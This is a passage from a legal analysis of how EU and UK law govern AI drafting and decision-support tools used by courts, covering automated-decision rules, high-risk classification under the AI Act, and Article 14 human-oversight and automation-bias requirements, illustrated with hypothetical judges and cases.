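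EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early draft of the member states' position that seemed to drop the change. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on the final text come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

The change to the contract exception would make little difference to courts, which cannot use that exception. Another part of the proposal may matter more to litigants because it could restrict requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for a dispute.

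### The UK's statutory test

The UK has left the EU but is still a member of the Council of Europe, so the Charter is still addressed to its courts. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put into statute a test that the European authorities had left to guidance. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers may also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

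The Act does not define "meaningful", so the regulator's guidance still matters. The Information Commissioner's Office, which first published its guidance on AI and data protection in 2020, expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret a recommendation and to consider all the available input data and other factors. Reviewers must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. Wilson and colleagues quote the regulator's insistence that "human input needs to be meaningful", and complain that suppliers and academic papers rarely make clear how to achieve this.

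Failing the UK test also has milder consequences than failing the EU one. An organisation in the EU has broken the law unless one of the three exceptions applies. A British organisation usually has to inform the person, let them comment, offer human intervention and allow a challenge, because the 2025 Act permits most solely automated decisions with these safeguards. The Act keeps a stricter rule mainly for sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

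### How far the test reaches courts

The GDPR applies to courts, but Article 55 bars data protection authorities, its usual enforcers, from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity", in order to protect judicial independence. In 2022 the Court of Justice read that phrase broadly, holding that it covered a Dutch court's practice of letting journalists see case documents. It almost certainly also covers a judge's use of a drafting tool in a pending case. Member states may assign supervision to a body inside the judiciary instead, and they may restrict the rights in Article 22 to protect judicial independence and judicial proceedings.

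Article 22 also protects only natural persons. If a judge signs one unexamined draft against a tenant and another against a property company, only the tenant can rely on the article.

In criminal matters, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. Under its Article 11, member states must prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The person's consent alone is not enough. The article also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity or health. As under the GDPR, the ordinary data protection authority may not supervise courts acting judicially.

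SCHUFA's reasoning may be most useful here, even though it was a GDPR case. Suppose a probation service scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and judges refuse release to nearly everyone above a certain score. The service is then in the same position as SCHUFA, and the judges are in the bank's. Article 11 is worded closely enough to Article 22 that the score could well count as the decision. And because the probation service is not a court, a data protection authority could investigate it without supervising any judge.

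A litigant who doubts that the judge examined the case can also rely on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires courts to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly. But a breach is hard to prove. In *Kraska v Switzerland* (1993), a federal judge had complained during the deliberations about not having had time to read all of the applicant's submissions. The European Court of Human Rights still found no violation, because it saw no evidence that the Swiss court had failed to examine the appeal with due care. A litigant in Kraska's position therefore needs evidence that the judges did not do their job, whereas Uber lost because it lacked evidence that its reviewers had done theirs.

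### Would SCHUFA cover a draft judgment?

Suppose software drafts the judgment in every small claim about a delayed flight, and the judges adopt 97% of the drafts unchanged. Much of the Court of Justice's reasoning in SCHUFA applies, because the software produces the draft automatically, the judgment has legal effects, and the draft settles the result in almost all cases. The court using the software might reply that a draft is only preparatory, but the Court of Justice rejected that argument about SCHUFA's scores.

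SCHUFA fits less well here because it involved three parties, and the Court relied on the gap in protection between the company that knew how the score worked and the bank that used it. If a court runs its own drafting tool, the gap is smaller because the passenger can direct any request to the body that decided the case. The gap grows again if a ministry or an outside supplier runs the tool and the judges cannot explain how it produced a draft.

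The high adoption rate is also ambiguous. Compensation for a delayed flight depends largely on the distance and the length of the delay, so good software should usually get it right, and a careful judge would adopt most of its drafts. A judge who has checked the flight times and the airline's excuse adopts the draft because it is correct, whereas the banks in SCHUFA's case refused loans because of the score.

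The reasoning probably covers drafts that judges adopt without examining them, but not drafts they examine first. If it applies, the judge's signature is not enough to make the judgment lawful. The state would need a law that authorises the automated decision, provides safeguards and satisfies the right to a fair trial.

### Six things to check, and two judges

The guidance and the rulings supply most of a working list for deciding whether a judge's involvement is meaningful:

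- **Authority.** The judge can reject or rewrite the output without asking anyone's permission.
- **Competence.** The judge knows the relevant law and also knows what kinds of mistake the tool makes.
- **Information.** The judge has the case file and whatever is available about the basis of the output.
- **Time.** The workload leaves enough time to examine the case. The European guidelines do not mention time, but Corrêa and colleagues name the lack of it as one reason why human review fails, along with over-reliance and lack of knowledge.
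- **Timing.** The review comes before the decision takes effect.
- **Evidence of actual consideration.** Something besides the signature shows that the judge thought about this case.

The first five are conditions that a court administration can largely create. The judge has to supply the consideration itself.

Two hypothetical judges, Keller and Moreau, work in different courts that use the same tool. A landlord claims €4,200 in unpaid rent and wants the tenant to leave. The tenant answers that the heating failed all winter. The tool drafts an order in the landlord's favour, rejecting the defence because the tenant never reported the fault. Each judge receives the same file and draft, and signs the draft unchanged.

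Before opening the draft, Keller reads the claim and the defence, adds up the missed payments from the bank statements and searches the correspondence for a complaint about the heating, but finds none. Keller then reads the draft, agrees with it and leaves a three-line note on the file. Moreau, who has sixty drafts to get through that day, reads the order on the last page, sees nothing odd and signs after a minute.

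| | Keller | Moreau |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Free to reject the draft | Free to reject the draft |
| Competence | Knows tenancy law, and that the tool sometimes misses attachments | Knows tenancy law, but has had no training on the tool |
| Information | Has the file and uses it | Has the file but sees only the draft |
| Time | Ten drafts that day | Sixty drafts that day |
| Timing | Signs before the order takes effect | Signs before the order takes effect |
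| Evidence | A note on the payments and the search for a complaint | A signature |

Keller's involvement is meaningful and Moreau's is nominal sign-off, although the tenant receives the same order from both. If the tool's draft had missed an email in which the tenant reported the broken heating, Keller would probably have found it and Moreau would not have. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, only Keller's court tracks the reasons that matter to the case. The override rate, the share of outputs that a judge changes, does not distinguish the two judges on this file because neither changed anything.

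Much of the fault lies with Moreau's court, which set the workload and provided no training. Telling Moreau to be more careful would achieve little while Moreau still has sixty drafts a day to review. If the court cut the number to ten and Moreau still signed each one after a minute, Moreau would be at fault.

Keller's note is good evidence because it records a search that the draft does not mention. It would be much weaker evidence if every file contained the same three lines, and no evidence if the tool had written them.

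### Why the AI Act still applies when a judge decides

Article 22 does not apply to a decision with genuine human involvement. The AI Act's human oversight duties, by contrast, apply to high-risk tools even when a person makes every decision. Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias in systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Keller's court therefore could not avoid Article 14 by proving that Keller examines every draft.

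A court can comply with Article 14 and still have judges who sign drafts without reviewing them. The article requires that the people overseeing a system be able to question and override it, but it does not require proof that they did so in a given case. Moreau could have a tool with clear warnings and an obvious button for rejecting drafts, and still sign after a minute.

The Charter and the Act also differ in their stated aims. Corrêa and colleagues observe that Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not mention human autonomy, which comes first in the Charter's principle of user control. They also criticise the Act for lacking rules on organisational oversight and on how long human oversight should last. A court that gives its judges a minute per draft would not break any express time limit in the Act, but it would struggle to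 argue that they can oversee the tool effectively.

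## Deciding whether a court's tool is high-risk

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so a court has to know how a tool is classified before it can work out what oversight the Act requires. If the tool is not high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to build in a way to override it or to oversee its use, although data protection law and the right to a fair trial still apply.

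To be high-risk, a court's tool must match a use listed in Annex III of the Act, usually point 8(a). A tool that matches is high-risk unless one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies. The provider classifies the tool before putting it on the market or into service, and national authorities can check the result. A court still needs to understand the rules, because it may be the provider or may depend on a supplier with a commercial reason to classify the tool as not high-risk.

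The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act.

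The Commission's draft guidelines were due on 2 February but came late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* links the delay to the postponement of the high-risk duties. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), calls the guidance rigorous but says it arrived just as the deadlines moved. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. None had appeared by early December, so a court that relies on the draft should note which version it used.

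### Point 8(a), phrase by phrase

Point 8(a) covers AI systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to assist it in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying legal rules to the facts of a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. The European Commission explains most of these phrases separately.

- **AI system.** The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to generate an output. GIADA 2, the Italian program that assigns criminal trials by adding up fixed points, may not be an AI system at all.
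- **Intended.** The provider's stated purpose decides the matter. It appears in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. What a particular judge does with the tool does not normally change its class.
- **Judicial authority.** This means courts and other bodies that exercise judicial functions. It excludes bodies that only manage the judiciary, as well as competition and data protection authorities. A ministry's drafting tool is still covered if judges are its intended users.
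- **On its behalf.** A court-appointed expert who uses AI to analyse a company's accounts, within the court's mandate and under its control, acts on the court's behalf. An expert hired by one of the parties does not, and neither do the parties' lawyers.
- **Assist.** The tool need not recommend a decision. It is enough that it helps in a way that is relevant to judicial decision-making.
- **Alternative dispute resolution.** The outcome must have legal effects for at least one party. An arbitration award usually does, while mediation that ends in a voluntary agreement usually does not.

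Point 8(a) of the Act joins research and application with "and", but the Commission reads the two as alternatives, because help with either matters a great deal to individual decisions. The Commission's reading makes the point considerably wider. A provider whose tool only interprets the law could argue that the literal wording requires both, and the Court of Justice might have to decide which reading is correct.

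The Commission treats criminal courts as law enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones, so point 6 of Annex III also applies to them. Point 6 includes tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Prosecutors normally fall under point 6 alone, although a sufficiently independent prosecutor's office may also count as a judicial authority.

A judge's review of the output does not affect this first step, because it does not change what the tool is for. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by writing "a judge must approve every draft" into the manual.

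Recital 61 explains that courts are on the list because of concerns about bias, errors and opacity when AI helps judges. It adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and no article of the Act expressly forbids a court from letting software decide a case. The main legal obstacles to a fully automated judgment are therefore in data protection law, the right to a fair trial and national constitutions.

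The recital also leaves out "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments and communication between staff. The Commission also lists checking court fee payments, finding delivery addresses and processing electronic signatures. Software for these tasks falls outside point 8(a), so its provider does not need an exception.

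### The four exceptions

A tool that matches point 8(a) can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It qualifies if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

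- **Performing a narrow procedural task.** The tool changes the form or arrangement of information without judging its value. It may mark exact duplicates or file documents in fixed folders. It may not hide documents, rank them by value or label some of them "less useful".
- **Improving finished human work.** A person has already completed the work and reached a result, which the tool then refines. It must not be intended to produce a materially different result.
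- **Detecting patterns or deviations.** The tool compares a completed human assessment with earlier ones and reports differences. It may not propose a new outcome, and its report may lead to a change only after a person has properly reviewed the case.
- **Performing a preparatory task.** The tool works before the assessment begins, for example by indexing files or linking to relevant statutes. A recommendation or evaluation of the specific case does not qualify.

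The draft has no court example of the third exception. Its main example is software that audits officials' past eligibility decisions without proposing outcomes in live cases. In a court, a similar tool might flag a judge's finished damages award as 40% above the local median. The exception could apply if the judge then reviews the evidence again. If judges lower their awards just to clear the warning, the tool is enforcing what the Charter calls a quantity-based norm. The provider has to classify the tool before anyone knows how judges will respond to it.

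None of the exceptions applies if the tool profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. Predicting which tenants will stop paying rent is profiling, so a tool that makes such predictions for judges remains high-risk even if its provider describes them as preparatory. Grouping litigants by age is not necessarily profiling.

A tool may also profile the judge. The Commission gives the example of recruitment software that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions. The exception for detecting deviations does not cover this software, because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. By the same reasoning, a tool that flags unusual awards might be exempt, but adding a rating of each judge's severity would make it high-risk.

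### What the provider must put on record

A provider that relies on an exception has to document its assessment before the tool goes on the market or into service. The European Commission expects the document to cover:

1. what the tool is for;
2. why it matches a use in Annex III;
3. which exception applies, and why;
4. why the tool does not profile people.

The provider must also register the tool in an EU database. The Commission originally proposed abolishing this duty for exempt systems, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes. The European Union kept the duty in the final Omnibus, calling it crucial for public accountability, but removed two items from the entry. One was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, so a court can still look up which exception a provider claims but no longer the reasons for it.

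National authorities can demand the full assessment, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the rules. The Act gives no such power to a court that is only a customer. The court can get the assessment by making it a condition of the tender. It should do so because an exemption removes the court's own high-risk duties as deployer, as well as the provider's.

### Sorting the tools courts use

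The European Commission works through fifteen court examples. Four are high-risk:

- a tool that analyses the facts and submissions and drafts a judgment or part of one;
- a tool that drafts small-claims decisions or orders for payment from structured data and templates;
- a tool that selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case and suggests how they apply;
- a tool that handles repetitive cases by grouping them and proposing text for the decision.

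The order for payment is the most surprising entry. The Commission allows no exception for it, even when nobody disputes the debt and the software does little more than fill in a template, because the output is so close to the decision. This affects the mass procedures in which courts have most to gain from automation, but there is a good reason for it, since a debtor who never replies depends on the judge to notice anything wrong with the claim. StruKI, the German tool that helps prepare costs orders in mass proceedings, would probably be high-risk on the same grounds.

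The other eleven examples fall outside point 8(a) or are exempt. Seven are close enough to judicial work that an added function could make them high-risk.

| Tool | Class under the draft | What could make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing hearings | Outside point 8(a) | Summarising or selecting the key arguments |
| Assigning cases by specialisation, workload or holidays | Outside point 8(a) | Assessing jurisdiction, or whether a case needs a panel |
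| Searching evidence and building a chronology | Outside point 8(a) | Evaluating the evidence or drawing conclusions from it |
| Searching a public case-law database | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case |
| Sorting new claims by type | Exempt, as a procedural or preparatory task | Recommending whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks |
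| Proofreading a judge's draft | Exempt, as an improvement | Changing the content |
| Checking a finished draft for unanswered factual questions | Exempt, as an improvement | Suggesting the answers or assessing credibility |

In each case the tool becomes high-risk when it does part of the judge's reasoning about a particular dispute. The classification does not depend on the tool's accuracy or importance. A transcription tool is not high-risk, because it does not analyse or evaluate what people said, even though its errors can change the outcome of a trial and the Commission accepts that they may affect fundamental rights. A tool that makes recommendations on admissibility is high-risk even if court staff review them afterwards.

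The Commission's draft guidelines give case assignment by workload as an example of ancillary administration. This is open to question, since Contini argues that assigning cases is a judicial prerogative in civil-law countries. If the final guidelines keep the example, Article 14 will not apply to most assignment software, and control over it will depend on national rules about who sets the criteria.

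The difference between "outside" and "exempt" matters mainly for paperwork, because a provider has to document and register an exempt tool but not one that is outside point 8(a). The draft is not entirely consistent about where search tools fall. The Commission places advanced search tools outside point 8(a) in its general explanation, but then lists a case-law database with natural-language search as inside and exempt. A cautious provider of a search tool would document and register it.

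The check for unanswered factual questions is also a borderline case. Under the Commission's account of the exemption, an improvement should not change anyone's legal position, but a judge who learns that a draft overlooks the tenant's complaint about the heating may well decide the case differently. The exemption makes sense only because the judge changes the decision after going back to the file. The result is still sensible, since such a tool gives a judge a reason to look at the evidence again.

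### Why modules are judged together

Most court software has several functions, and it does not work for a supplier to classify each one separately, as the repetitive-cases example shows. The tool in that example has three functions. The first extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims. The second searches past decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning. The third proposes an outcome and supplies passages of text for the judgment.

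The first function, grouping cases, could count as preparatory on its own and so be exempt. The second looks much like a search engine. But the groups determine which past cases the tool finds, and those cases determine the text it proposes, so an error in the first function can carry through to the draft. If the tool groups a passenger whose flight was cancelled with those whose flights were merely late, the judge may receive a well-written draft based on the wrong line of cases.

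The European Commission therefore assesses the combined components as one system and classifies it as high-risk. The same applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out linked actions towards a goal. A component can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. A tool that anonymises judgments after the court publishes the result would normally keep its exemption, even if the same company sells the drafting software.

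In CEPEJ's catalogue, some countries list the modules of one large system as separate tools. Assessing these entries one by one would make several of them look exempt. A court that uses the catalogue as a starting point should instead diagram which tools pass information to each other, classify the connected ones together, and repeat this whenever a supplier adds a feature. For example, a transcription service that gains a "key points" button in an update may have become part of a high-risk system, even though the court has bought nothing new.

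### Summaries that shape what a judge reads

None of the fifteen examples is a tool that simply summarises a case file for the judge, although summarising was among the uses that courts mentioned most often in CEPEJ's survey on generative AI. The European Commission deals with other kinds of summary:

- A plain-language version of a finished judgment, for the press or the public, is outside point 8(a).
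- Summaries of published decisions in a case-law database are exempt.
- Transcription software that goes on to summarise the key arguments may be high-risk.
- A tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk.

Under the draft's tests, a provider would have a weak argument that summarising a file is preparatory because it comes before the judge's assessment and proposes no result. A preparatory output has to be general, and the summary is about one case. Summarising is not a narrow procedural task either, since a tool that labels documents "less useful" fails that test, and a summary does much the same to everything it leaves out. If it omits the email in which a tenant reported the broken heating, a judge who reads only the summary will not know to look for it.

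The Commission treats a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence as organising material without evaluating it. But building a timeline requires deciding which events belong on it and what to do when two witnesses give different dates. Software that makes these decisions without disclosing them is interpreting the facts. A chronology that lists every dated event, shows conflicting dates side by side and links each entry to its source fits the Commission's description much better.

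Until the final guidelines settle the question, a court would be wise to treat any summary of a pending case as high-risk if judges are likely to read it instead of the file. Wrongly treating a summary as high-risk would lead to some unnecessary oversight, but wrongly treating it as lower-risk would leave judges relying on a tool that wasn't designed for them to question.

### Chatbots that judges choose themselves

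A judge who pastes the pleadings into a general chatbot and asks which side has the better case is using it for a task in point 8(a). Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends mostly on how its provider presents it. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes the excluded use.

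On that reading, quite a few general chatbots could be high-risk today, but a provider can change this by rewriting its materials. If the provider clearly and consistently excludes judicial work, a judge who ignores the exclusion is using the chatbot outside its intended purpose, and that use alone does not make the chatbot high-risk. The judge could then be relying on it for the tasks that point 8(a) describes, without the safeguards in Article 14.

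Under Article 25, whoever changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court administration that deliberately configures a general chatbot to draft judgments would probably be doing this. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply technical documentation and explain the system's known limitations. This obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, so the court could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

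It is less clear whether a single judge changes a chatbot's purpose by typing a prompt. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may answer this. Until then, a court can set its own rule on what judges may use general chatbots for. For example, it could allow proofreading but limit research on the facts and law of a pending case to tools whose providers have classified and documented them for that purpose.

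## What Article 14 requires the system to let a person do

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider may breach Article 14 by supplying a tool that makes careful checking impractical, but a judge does not breach it by signing a draft unread.

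Suppose a court buys a tool that processes the pleadings and evidence in civil claims, searches past decisions and drafts the reasons for judgment. These tasks almost certainly make it high-risk. In one case, a builder claims €8,600 for a new bathroom. The homeowner refuses to pay because the shower leaks, a defence that works only if they complained within two months. They did so in a handwritten letter, which is in the file as a scan. The tool cannot process handwriting, so its draft finds for the builder and states that the homeowner never complained.

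### The provider's duty and its limits

According to the European Commission's online text of Article 14, oversight should particularly address risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. A provider should therefore not defend a carelessly built tool by saying that a judge will correct its errors.

Oversight also has to deal with "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Even if the instructions tell judges to read the file before the draft, some will open the draft first. A provider that knows how busy courts are can foresee this, so the design should work for those judges too.

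Oversight measures must be proportionate. A tool that drafts reasons overnight for every new file probably needs stronger measures than one that drafts only when a judge asks, and an eviction calls for more care than a parking charge. The five abilities in Article 14(4) apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that one of them matters less for its product. A court should get that argument in writing before it buys the product.

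Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the drafting tool could check its own citations against a case-law database, or the provider could use the manual to instruct judges to check them. Such an instruction takes the provider one sentence to write but leaves the court with many hours of checking. Article 14 does not clearly rank the two approaches, but it refers to building measures in "when technically feasible", so a court can reasonably ask why the provider has left a feasible check to the judges.

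### What the instructions must contain

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text of the provision on transparency, a high-risk system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". For the drafting tool, the most important contents would be:

- its intended purpose, and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which using it could endanger fundamental rights;
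- its accuracy, how the provider measured it, and known conditions that reduce it, such as handwriting;
- information that helps the court interpret the drafts;
- the human oversight measures;
- maintenance, software updates and any changes the provider has already planned;
- how to collect and interpret the logs, the system's automatic records of its own operation.

The accuracy of written reasons is hard to measure. If a provider measured how closely drafts resemble past judgments, the bathroom draft could score well even though its central finding is false. A more useful measure would be how often drafts in test cases left out a document that mattered.

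The provider writes the instructions for the deployer, but Article 14 covers what the individuals who oversee the system must be able to do. If the court leaves the instructions in a procurement folder, the provider may have met its duty under Article 13 even though no judge has learned about the problem with handwriting.

### Understanding what the tool can and cannot do

Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including by detecting anomalies. In the bathroom case, the judge needs to know that the tool cannot process handwriting and that this file contains some. The screen should therefore list the documents the tool could not process. The list should appear next to the finding that the homeowner never complained, because the missing letter would change that finding.

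Monitoring is difficult for a judge working alone. If an update makes the tool overlook counterclaims, each judge may see only one odd draft and not suspect a wider fault. The provider could let every judge report faults quickly and see what colleagues have reported.

A judge does not have this ability in practice if the court relies on a training slide warning that "results may vary with document quality", because the judge could remember the warning and still not know that the tool missed the letter.

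### Staying aware of automation bias

The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the output. A banner on every draft saying that AI can make mistakes is the easiest way to do this, but judges will probably stop noticing it within a few weeks, and it doesn't show them which sentence to check.

The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guide to Article 14. The provider builds in a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether people notice. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error in a live case could cause a real error. The bathroom case would make a good test file, because a judge who signed the draft would experience automation bias firsthand.

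The interface can also make over-reliance less likely in live cases, for example by withholding the proposed result until the judge has opened the main documents. The judge could still open them without reading them, but it would be harder to start with the system's conclusion.

### Interpreting the output correctly

A draft judgment can be hard to interpret even though it is ordinary prose. "The homeowner did not complain within two months" could mean that the tool found evidence of this, that the builder alleges it, or that the tool found no complaint in the documents it could process. The judge has to be able to tell which, so the interface should link each factual statement to its source and clearly mark those that have none. It should also link each legal proposition to the paragraph of the decision it comes from.

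AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which set out what would have changed the result. In the bathroom case, one might be that the claim would fail if the homeowner had complained by 3 March. That would tell the judge what to look for. However, the provider would have to make the tool rerun the case with the changed fact, since a language model can write a plausible counterfactual without doing so. An "explain" button that only generates more text would not give the judge this ability in practice.

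### Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output

Article 14 lists several ways to refuse an output, and they require different functions. The judge should be able to open the file and write the judgment without generating a draft. A judge who has generated one should be able to discard it or change "the claim succeeds" to "the claim fails". Reversing an output means undoing an effect it has already had. A judge usually cannot take back a judgment once the court has delivered it, so the tool should send nothing to the parties until the judge has signed.

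The work each option takes matters as much as whether the option exists. Suppose the judge finds the letter and changes the result, but the draft still contains six pages of reasons for the opposite result. The judge could have accepted the draft with one click but needs an afternoon to override it. The provider could reduce that extra work by letting the judge correct the finding about the complaint and generate new reasons from the corrected finding. The judge would still have to check the new reasons, and would also see that the tool can argue convincingly for either side.

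If judges had to do extra paperwork to reject a draft, they might rarely use the override function, and the tool would also become prescriptive in the Charter's sense. AESIA wants systems to record both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. A court needs those records to calculate an override rate, but they can discourage judges from overriding the system if the court president uses them to monitor judges.

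### Intervening and stopping

Article 14 also requires a way to intervene in the system or interrupt it, such as a "stop" button that halts it "in a safe state". A judge using the drafting tool may only need to cancel a draft, but the court needs a way to suspend the whole tool when a fault affects many cases.

Suppose the court discovers that the tool has been overlooking handwritten letters for three months. The court should be able to suspend the tool the same day, block the unsigned drafts and identify the judgments that judges have already signed. In a safe state, judges could still open their files and no deadline or hearing date would disappear. AESIA also mentions a business continuity plan, which for a court means having enough staff to work without the tool.

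A stop button is of little use if the case-management system forces judges to use the tool, or if only the supplier can suspend it and the helpdesk takes a week to reply.

### Why awareness is a weak remedy

The clause on automation bias is the most unusual of the five because it regulates a state of mind. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that it appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The legislative history does not explain why the Act names only this one. An earlier opinion of the European Parliament referred to experiments on automation bias, but the Act's recitals leave this out.

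Psychologists understand automation bias mainly as a problem of attention, so knowing about it does not remove it. A tired judge with sixty drafts to review may know all about it and still miss the homeowner's letter. Giving the judge fewer drafts would help, but it would not make the judge more aware of the bias, so the clause, read literally, does not require it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as only a duty to notify.

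The Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias is also influenced by workload, training and the working environment, which the court controls as deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers' separate duty to appoint competent, supported overseers should include enabling awareness of the bias, as far as deployers control its causes. Their reading is sensible, since no interface can make up for an impossible workload, but a court could object that the Act does not expressly say so.

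A provider could also warn people so much that they distrust good outputs. If the tool marked every paragraph as doubtful, judges might ignore the warnings, or reject a correct draft and decide against the party who should have won. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate people's own errors more readily than errors they make by following a machine. That choice fits the judge's role, but some litigants may lose because of it.

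Proving automation bias in a single case is harder still. If the judge signs the bathroom draft, they may have trusted the tool too much, but they may also have read the letter and found it unconvincing, or missed it for reasons unrelated to the software. Researchers usually need many decisions to demonstrate a bias, and re-enacting the court's process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect parties to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the warnings users received and the time stamps on their decisions. It would take a series of eight-page drafts, each signed after forty seconds, to make a fairly persuasive case.

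Courts pose a further problem because nothing outside the legal process establishes the correct judgment. An appeal court can replace one decision with another, but it cannot check either against a known right answer, as a laboratory can with a blood test.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose reading the clause as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They rely on the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". This is a strong argument, because a warning that affects no one does not make oversight more effective. A provider facing a substantial fine would reply that the clause uses the word "aware". No court can settle the point until the duties apply.

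Laux and Ruschemeier also want technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. This would keep the standards from becoming outdated and would cover people who distrust software too much. But they acknowledge that the causes of these biases and the remedies for them are still uncertain. A small supplier of court software would struggle to work out from the research what it had to do, and could probably find a study to support its existing design.

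To apply the research in practice, they suggest either testing each oversight arrangement or using a checklist that psychologists have approved. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same choice. Checklists are easy to apply but can certify oversight that does not work. Tests provide real evidence, but they need expertise and their results may not transfer from one setting to another. One of the paper's sample checklist items is that the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much. The banner on the drafting tool would arguably satisfy it.

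Planting errors in drafts makes testing more practical. In the bathroom case, the tester only needs to check whether the judge noticed that the draft had overlooked a letter, and can do this without knowing the correct judgment. For errors of fact, at least, this largely avoids the problem of having no right answer to test against. It works less well when a draft weighs the evidence badly, because competent judges may disagree about how to weigh it.

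Laux and Ruschemeier's last suggestion is to require providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming that a tool is exempt from the high-risk rules. This would be useful for a tool that compares a judge's finished award with earlier ones, since the judge may defer to the comparison. But it would probably require a change in the law. Laux and Ruschemeier thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The Omnibus did amend it in 2026, but left Article 14 unchanged.

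### Two people for a face match, one for a judgment

Article 14(5) is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate, and a wrong match in these areas can do great harm.

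The rule exists because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned, according to *Recital 73*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act's explanatory passage on oversight. An incorrect judgment can too, and a family that loses its home because of an unexamined draft may be worse off than someone security staff stop by mistake.

The Act does not explain the difference, but some reasons are plausible. Two people can compare the same pair of photographs and answer the same factual question, whereas two judges may reasonably disagree about whether a builder's work was defective. Each country also has its own rules on which cases need one judge and which need a panel. Requiring a second judge for every AI-assisted judgment would cancel much of the time saved, and appeals already provide a second check.

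An appeal protects only people who bring one, though, and a debtor who never answered the claim is unlikely to appeal. National law could require a second reader for a few kinds of case, such as undefended evictions that use AI drafts. The second reader would need to see the file before learning what the first had decided. Otherwise the second reader could sign without really reviewing the case, as the first may have done. The recital accepts log entries as a record of the two biometric checks, but nobody could tell from a record of two clicks whether both people had looked at the result.

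### The missing standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains that following one creates a "presumption of conformity" once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Public authorities then have to show that the system does not comply. In the Dutch case on deactivated drivers, Uber had to prove that its human review was real, whereas a provider that follows a weak oversight standard would start with the presumption in its favour.

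The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the standard on human oversight as still under development.

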